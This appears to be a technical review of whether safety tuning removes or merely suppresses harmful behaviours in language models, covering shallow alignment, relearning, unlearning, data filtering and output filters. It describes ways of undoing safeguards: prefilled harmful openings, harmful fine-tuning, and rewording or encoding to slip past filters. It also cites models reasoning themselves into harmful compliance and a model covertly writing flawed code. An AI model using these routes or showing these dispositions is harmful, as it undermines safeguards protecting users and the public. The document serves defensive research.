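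After Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model at a low learning rate, it no longer reported the number of a's in its input, but deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored this ability. A linear classifier could also recover that number from the model's internal state. They call the step that fine-tuning added a wrapper, because it transforms the output of an old ability and leaves the ability intact. A higher learning rate sometimes did more damage to the original ability.

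In this task, counting a's remained useful for producing the new answer. An unwanted behaviour may have no such use after tuning. However, refusal does depend on one ability that predates tuning, recognising harmful requests. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), simple classifiers distinguished harmful from ordinary requests with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers, in both base and chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the chat models, but not the base models, the middle layers then linked harmful requests to negative words, and the later layers linked them to the opening of a refusal.

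The classifiers may have detected something simpler than harm. The harmful requests came from public test sets and the ordinary ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the two groups probably differed in topic and style. Accuracy was already close to 80% after a single layer, which suggests that the classifiers relied largely on vocabulary. A model could also recognise a request for a dangerous procedure without knowing the procedure.

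### Safety tuning in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The comparison covers all the tuning the chat versions received, so it does not isolate the effect of the KL-penalised stage.

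Base models give far fewer harmful answers when their answers begin with a refusal. The base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to 14.4% when its answer had to start with "I apologize" and 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. Tuning can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words. Consistent with this, when the chat models were given the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as that opening grew longer.

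Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that this is what the standard objective asks for. The argument is easiest to see by applying the reweighting formula to one token at a time:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid y_{<t}\big]}$$

The fraction divides how promising the answer looks after token t by how promising it looked before. If the first few tokens determine the reward, the fraction equals 1 from then on, and every later token keeps its reference probability. Young proves the matching result for training. The gradient at each position is a covariance between the choice of token and the expected harm of the finished answer, so it is zero once earlier tokens have determined the harm. Young concludes from this that standard objectives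 cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised.

The conclusion holds only if the opening fully determines whether the answer is harmful, and measurements by Qi and colleagues suggest that it does not. After "I apologize", the base Llama 2 still gave a harmful answer about one time in seven, while the chat version never did. A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the reference model opens compliantly 90% of the time and with a refusal otherwise. After a compliant opening, the answer is harmful 90% of the time, and after a refusal it is always harmless. The reward is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, and β is 0.1.

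| Model | Compliant openings | Harmful after a compliant opening | Harmful overall | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.190 |
| Best model that changes only the opening | 0.11% | 90% | 0.10% | 0.770 |
| Exact optimum | 47% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.834 |

Answers from the exact optimum often open compliantly but almost always continue harmlessly. Shallow tuning achieves about 90% of the possible gain in the objective, yet after a compliant opening it leaves a harmful continuation as likely as before. So when an opening leaves any doubt about the rest of the answer, shallow tuning comes from failing to reach the reweighted distribution, not from the reweighting itself.

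Real runs can easily get stuck at the shallow solution. In the example, only about one answer in 900 opens compliantly at that point, so a model that trains on its own answers seldom sees what follows such an opening. Qi and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning has the same gap, because people do not naturally write refusals that begin with part of a harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so it learns little from the later tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A first token at 2% gets a push of 0.98, while a later token at 99% gets 0.01. Their theorem assumes that later tokens have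 probabilities close to 1, but in their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the average probability levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still about half its maximum. They therefore describe these results as support for a softer version of the assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to the structure of next-token training in general, in which early tokens affect every later prediction.

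If these explanations are right, a different training method should produce deeper changes, and there is some evidence that it does. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to refusals, its predictions for later tokens moved further from the base model's, and several common attacks worked less well. Young shows that the optimum under a penalty for failing to switch to a refusal is also a reweighting, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. Adding 5 nats would raise a 1% chance of recovery to 60%.

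*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses a request and then makes a decision. The divergence produced by safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The location of the safety-relevant change therefore depends on where the model decides, which fits the gradient argument. The first-token pattern is specific to particular training recipes.

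The training method also changes how a model represents refusal internally. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. In all three models, plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced internal refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the direction produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal grew gradually across the layers after training with reasoning, but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods.

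ORPO suppressed harmful answers most overall, but its effect varied between tests. On Llama, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 65.5% to 1.2% on one test and from 55.5% to 21.8% on another. These results concern how a model refuses. A compact or fragile refusal mechanism makes it easier for a suppressed behaviour to return, but it is not direct evidence that the mechanism producing the behaviour has survived.

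### Revived or relearned

A tuned model can lose its safety behaviour quickly when someone trains it further. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on a small set of harmful answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates. This suggests that the earlier tuning had not removed the harmful behaviour, though the model may instead have relearned it from the new examples.

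A behaviour's quick return under further training is evidence that it survived only if a model that never had the behaviour learns it more slowly from the same training. Jain and colleagues ran this control on small models that write children's stories. Some models had learned in pretraining to write stories with plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop, using three methods based on filtering out twists. They then trained these models, and a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining, on stories with twists.

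| Model | Stories with a twist at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix-and-match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never pretrained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

(These are the results for the higher of two learning rates.)

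Two of the methods had not suppressed twists much to begin with. The fairest comparison is between the second row and the control, which both started at 12%. The tuned model reached 56% in 30 steps, more than the control reached in 300. The percentages fluctuate, which suggests that each is based on few stories, but the training loss shows a similar difference. It fell quickly in the tuned models, within 30 to 300 steps, and never got as low in the controls.

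The models being compared need to start at the same probability of the behaviour, because a more probable behaviour returns sooner, whatever the state of the machinery that produces it. Suppose that training on examples raises the log-odds of a behaviour at a rate of 1 − p, where p is its current probability. Reaching even odds then takes about 10 units of training from a probability of one in ten thousand, and about 29 units from one in a trillion. A tuned model could therefore relearn a behaviour faster than a control only because its output probabilities had fallen less far. Evidence about the weights has to come from a difference in speed that remains when both models start at the same probability, as in the second row, or from an intervention without training, like the one on GPT-2.

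These controls tested supervised fine-tuning in very small models. An equivalent test of preference tuning with a KL penalty in a large model would need two pretraining runs, one with the behaviour and one without, each followed by the same tuning and further training.

### The elasticity argument

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes two explanations researchers have given for the fragility of safety tuning, one based on the geometry of gradients and the other on a shift in the distribution of outputs. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make an influential argument closer to the second in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, where they treat a language model as a compressor.

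A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. Suppose a model has been fitted to N₁ tokens of pretraining text and N₂ tokens of tuning text, at an average of c₁ and c₂ bits per token. The total length is then

$$L=N_1c_1+N_2c_2$$

A network has limited capacity, so at some point it can compress one set better only by compressing the other worse. At the best balance, a small shift of capacity between the two leaves the total unchanged:

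$$N_1\,dc_1+N_2\,dc_2=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad dc_2=-\frac{N_1}{N_2}\,dc_1$$

If a model is pretrained on two trillion tokens of text and tuned on 20 million, the pretraining set is 100,000 times larger. Compressing the tuning text worse by 0.1 bits per token then adds as much to the total compressed length as compressing the pretraining text better by a millionth of a bit per token removes. When the model is trained further on new data, its fit to the tuning text therefore changes far more than its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this result with a more detailed model of compression, and call the tendency to return to the pretrained distribution "elasticity".

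In experiments, fine-tuning a model in the opposite direction to its original tuning undid that tuning quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model neared its pretrained behaviour. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

The argument is weak because it assumes a model fitted to all the data together, whereas developers train in stages. Later training usually includes no pretraining text, so its loss does not favour a return to the pretrained distribution. The ratio of dataset sizes may still matter indirectly, for instance if long pretraining gives the network structures that brief tuning cannot replace. The quick early change also has another possible explanation: the new examples directly train the old behaviour, and change often slows as a behaviour becomes common. Without a comparison with models that never had the behaviour, the curve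 cannot show whether the model is returning to its earlier state or simply learning from the new examples.

### Losing safety after harmless training

Relearning is a less likely explanation when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models that other developers had trained to reason step by step about mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, the figure was between 60% and 95%. The pattern held for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and for supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. One of the training sets had only about 1,000 examples. (The researchers counted an answer as unsafe from level 2 on a five-point scale, so the figures include mild cases.)

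The models could still recognise harmful requests, classifying 95–99% of them as unsafe when asked directly. In a substantial share of the unsafe answers, the model's written reasoning led it to comply, for example through the assumption that a request to steal credit card data came from a security professional. Yong and Bach searched one training set for the usual phrases of this kind and found none.

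They also measured an internal direction that separates compliance from refusal. On the harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had strongly negative values along this direction before reasoning training and strongly positive values after it. They describe the result as a more compliant persona.

Problems in mathematics cannot teach a model how to commit fraud, so whatever knowledge the unsafe answers contain must have survived safety tuning. The models' readiness to use that knowledge may be new, however, because reasoning training rewards finishing every problem and may have taught them to always produce an answer. To test whether it is new, one could give the same training to a model that has the same knowledge but whose pretraining text contained no examples of people complying with such requests.

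Refusal returned just as quickly. When Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, it refused over 95% of harmful requests. If a fast return proves that a behaviour survived, then refusal survived too, and the network was capable of both refusal and compliance, with a little training enough to switch between them.

### Narrow training and broad personas

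In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This broad change did not appear when the user in the training data asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class. The code alone was not enough to cause the change, so what it implied about the writer's intentions seems to have mattered.

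This is what we would expect if the model is a mixture of writers. Someone who secretly plants flaws in code probably also writes other malicious text, so training that makes the flawed code more likely can raise that writer's share of the mixture, and with it the probability of the other malicious text. OpenAI researchers later found an internal feature that fits this account. It responds to morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and it became more active after narrow training on bad advice or flawed code.

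The model did not copy the broad behaviour from the training examples, which did not contain it, but it could have developed a new disposition by generalising from deceptive code to other kinds of deception. Finding a feature for malicious characters shows only that the model could represent them, as any model that predicts fiction well must. A model pretrained on text without malicious characters would again be the deciding control. If narrow training still made that model broadly malicious, the persona would come from the new training rather than from something earlier tuning had suppressed.

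## Attempts to remove a behaviour instead of suppressing it

Researchers have pretrained models on text with a whole subject removed (medicine or hazardous biology, though not malicious characters). They can judge suppression by comparing a suppressed model with one that never learned the subject. Developers can also change the KL penalty's reference distribution, try to erase knowledge after pretraining, or place a filter between the model and the user. Each approach could remove a behaviour in some senses but not in others.

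| Intervention | Zero probability | Negligible under a stated class of prompts | Capability absent from the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer reference in the KL penalty | No | Possible | No |
| Labelling bad text in pretraining | No | Possible | No |
| Leaving text out of pretraining | No | Yes, unless the prompt supplies the knowledge | Largely, for specific knowledge |
| Unlearning | No | Possible | Intended, but the evidence is mostly against it |
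| Filter outside the model | Yes, for whatever it recognises | Possible | No |

### A safer reference for harmful prompts

Su and colleagues keep the KL penalty but change what it compares. When a training prompt x asks for something harmful, they penalise divergence from the reference model's answers to a safer version of the prompt, x_s. In their main experiment, x_s is the same request after a sentence asking for a response that follows community guidelines and ethical standards. Harmless prompts stay as they are. The optimum becomes

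$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose the reference model answers harmfully 50% of the time when given a bare request and 10% of the time with the safe sentence in front. If Δ/β is 2, the ordinary optimum answers harmfully 12% of the time and the new optimum 1.5%. The safe sentence cuts the starting odds of a harmful answer by a factor of nine, which has the same effect as raising Δ/β from 2 to 4.2.

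Su and colleagues prove that the new optimum erases any harmful answer that the reference model could give to x but not to x_s. No such answer exists in a network with a softmax, because the softmax gives every answer some probability. Their framework also assumes that the concept in a prompt, not its wording, determines which answers are possible, so adding a prefix, which changes only the wording, cannot rule any out. The method therefore still reweights answers, though from a better starting point.

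They tested a DPO version on a publicly available fine-tuned model, using two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They made each request directly and with ten kinds of attack, and averaged the success rates. MT-Bench scores helpfulness out of ten.

| Model | HarmBench | HarmBench with system prompt | AdvBench | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.47% | 39.28% | 40.09% | 6.3 |
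| DPO | 42.00% | 35.80% | 28.40% | 6.8 |
| DPO with the safer reference | 36.95% | 30.70% | 20.89% | 6.6 |

The improvement is small, and more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeed. The 36.95% average comes from the best of four safe sentences. The other three gave averages between 38.63% and 41.90%, so the weakest made almost no difference. Adding the sentence to every training prompt, harmful or not, left three of the four models worse than ordinary DPO did.

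The second column helps explain why so many attacks still succeed. Placing Mistral's default system prompt before each request lowered the ordinary DPO model's attack success rate to 35.80%, slightly below the new objective's rate without that prompt. Su and colleagues compare their method to context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a helpful prefix were always present. Such training can make a model only as safe as the prefix would, and 39.28% of attacks still succeeded against the fine-tuned model with the system prompt. The safer reference also applies only to training prompts that GPT-3.5 had labelled harmful, whereas many attacks use prompts that look quite different.

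### Labelling bad text during pretraining

Another option is to apply preferences before the model has learned to imitate everything in its training text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of doing this, using models of 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The most successful, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score from a reward function. The model learns from all the text, and developers later prompt it with the "good" marker when generating output.

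Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also did better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same feedback. The score for leaks of personal information was 0.0013 when markers covered all of training, 0.0018 when they covered only the second half and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. We can learn little about very rare text from these averages, because the researchers sampled with top-p at 0.9.

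In his thesis, Korbak treats conditional training as another way to condition a model on human preferences. The mixture picture describes this method almost literally, since the model learns both good and bad writing, and the marker is strong evidence for the good kind. Anyone who can change the marker can still get the bad writing, and perhaps so can anyone whose prompt outweighs it. When another model searched for ten rounds for prompts that would elicit bad text, the conditionally trained models resisted much better than ordinary ones, but their scores for bad text kept rising with no clear plateau.

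The same experiments tested reward-weighted regression, a direct form of reweighting. It multiplies the training loss on each segment of text by exp(r/β), so the model would ideally learn the distribution of the training text reweighted by reward. It reduced bad text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. Reweighting from the start of training therefore does not guarantee strong suppression.

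Korbak and colleagues left the bad text in the training data because they thought filtering it out would reduce the model's general capability too much. In their tests, filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing bad text in the model's output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general capability more than any other method.

### Leaving a subject out

Later experiments with larger models provide stronger support for filtering when the target is specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8–9% of all documents. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless.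 This two-stage version used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models scored at about chance when they judged possible answers to biothreat questions one at a time, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers had to choose the questions carefully because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

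If preference tuning follows filtering, the KL penalty helps the developer, because at the exact optimum it limits how far an answer's probability can rise as well as fall. An answer that filtering has made extremely improbable can therefore stay improbable. This protection is weak when β is small, and it ends when someone trains the model on new text without a penalty.

Filtering training data cannot stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the models trained on filtered data did well, because every capable model has learned to find an answer in a passage and repeat it. A search tool could therefore supply much of what filtering removed, at least where the information is easy to find.

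*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered one. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to the model's ability in biology, because a document about something else may contain a few medical sentences.

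Developers of biological models already use data filtering as a safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had yet tested how well such filtering withstands further training in models of this kind.

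### Whether unlearning deletes knowledge or hides it

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. One of them, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activations on harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original ones, while keeping its activations on ordinary text the same. When attackers can only write prompts, circuit breaking works about as well as filtering the training data. It works better than filtering when the prompt contains the answer to a biothreat question, because models with circuit breaking often still failed to answer.

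O'Brien and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not particularly related to biological threats. The models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their biothreat knowledge, but the filtered models gained none. The filtered models serve as a control, which most relearning experiments lack. They show that WikiText did not teach the answers, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had them in their weights. One likely reason for the quick recovery is that circuit breaking trains only small additions to the weights in six layers, so a little more training can cancel its effect.

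Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the network's internal representation of unwanted text towards a random vector. After RMU, a model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. Yet at 1.8 billion parameters, it matched an unfiltered model after training on 13 times fewer medical tokens than the token-filtered model needed. A model that starts further behind should normally take longer to catch up, so the RMU model's faster recovery suggests that RMU left much of the knowledge in place.

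Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried suppressing medical knowledge during training. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the corpus, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made a sample of the removed text less likely. The table compares models of about a billion parameters. The first two columns of figures show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers. The last column shows how much training on medical articles each model needed to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model.

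| Method | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology | Tokens to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The RMU model was the worst at medicine before the attack, but it recovered with one-fourteenth of the training needed by the model with suppression throughout pretraining. Poor performance is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge.

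Suppression may work so well partly because the researchers supply the unwanted text instead of waiting for the model to write it. Training therefore keeps pushing strongly against that text even as it becomes rare, unlike reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. This kind of suppression also lacks the lower limit that the KL penalty places on probability.

Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of these models' pretraining data. Document filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, which seems to conflict with the resistance to 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. But the two experiments measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering questions about biological threats requires specific facts. Recovery in the table therefore does not mean the model has regained all its medical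 knowledge. After a longer attack, the model with suppression still scored lower on medical questions than the filtered one.

Another approach controls where the network stores unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Gradient routing directs what the model learns from harmful text into a chosen subset of the weights, which developers can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents an improved version and explains that it might tolerate imperfect labels because some unlabelled harmful text also affects the chosen weights. Earlier work found that the approach still worked when only half of the harmful examples had labels. If it works in large models, it would come closer than other unlearning methods to removing the knowledge from the weights.

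### Filters outside the model

A filter that blocks bad answers gives zero probability only to the texts it recognises, and real filters miss some bad answers and block some harmless ones. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and a filter misses 5% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers. Harmful answers then make up 0.05% of what users see, down from 1%, but slightly more than half of the blocked answers are harmless.

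Attackers can also look for answers that a filter misses. If they have a prompt that always makes the model comply, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed with 99.4% probability. Encoding the answer or asking for it in another language could make the filter miss far more than 5%. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers on users' prompts to block many attacks but not all, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found easy ways around classifiers in deployed systems.

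An outside filter doesn't change the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Its two advantages over retraining are that developers can update it as soon as they discover a new attack and switch it off for users they trust.

### What removal costs

The biology column in the table shows that every method damages biology as well as medicine. The damage to biology is smaller, but a biologist would notice it. A developer who removed dangerous virology from a model would probably also weaken its knowledge of some vaccine research.

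Removal can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that this model had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. That would explain why their filtered models were poor at distinguishing one medical specialty from another. A developer would have difficulty getting such a model to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology.

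Some behaviours are not tied to a subject that a developer could leave out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text, and a few examples in the prompt could still elicit bad behaviour. O'Brien's team hypothesise that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm need no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text.

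Flattery and deceit are probably even harder to filter. Novels, job references, advertisements and thank-you letters all contain flattery, and a model trained without them would understand people badly. Filtering outputs is also difficult, because "You're right" is flattery only if the user is wrong. Detecting deceit may require information about what the model had worked out, which the answer alone does not reveal. Developers therefore have little choice but to rely on training that makes these behaviours rarer.

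### When suppression is enough

Many developers need only the second kind of removal, in which the behaviour has negligible probability under the prompts their users will write. A company that keeps its weights private can prevent outsiders from retraining the model or altering its activations, so whether any prompt can elicit a dangerous procedure matters much more than whether the weights still contain it.

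Suppose a service receives ten million prompts a day, the reference model would answer 1% of them harmfully, and the developer wants less than one harmful answer a year. Suppression must then reduce the rate to about 3 in 10 billion, which requires a Δ/β of about 17. At β = 0.1, this is a reward gap of 1.7, well within the range of many reward models. If the same gap held on every prompt, it would also prevent most long prompts from eliciting harmful answers.

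Suppression can be preferable to removal because it keeps knowledge that doctors and researchers need. Circuit breaking, a suppression method, also withstood prompts containing the missing information, while filtering the training data did not. Combining the two methods improved resistance to several attacks. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the missing subject and also put the answer in the prompt, none of their defences worked.

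It is hard to show that suppression covers the prompts that matter. Sampling cannot feasibly confirm a rate this low even on ordinary prompts, let alone on prompts an attacker designed. Developers also keep training their models, and many let customers fine-tune them. The WikiText result shows that such training can undo suppression unintentionally, so a developer who relies on suppression has to retest the model after every change to its weights.
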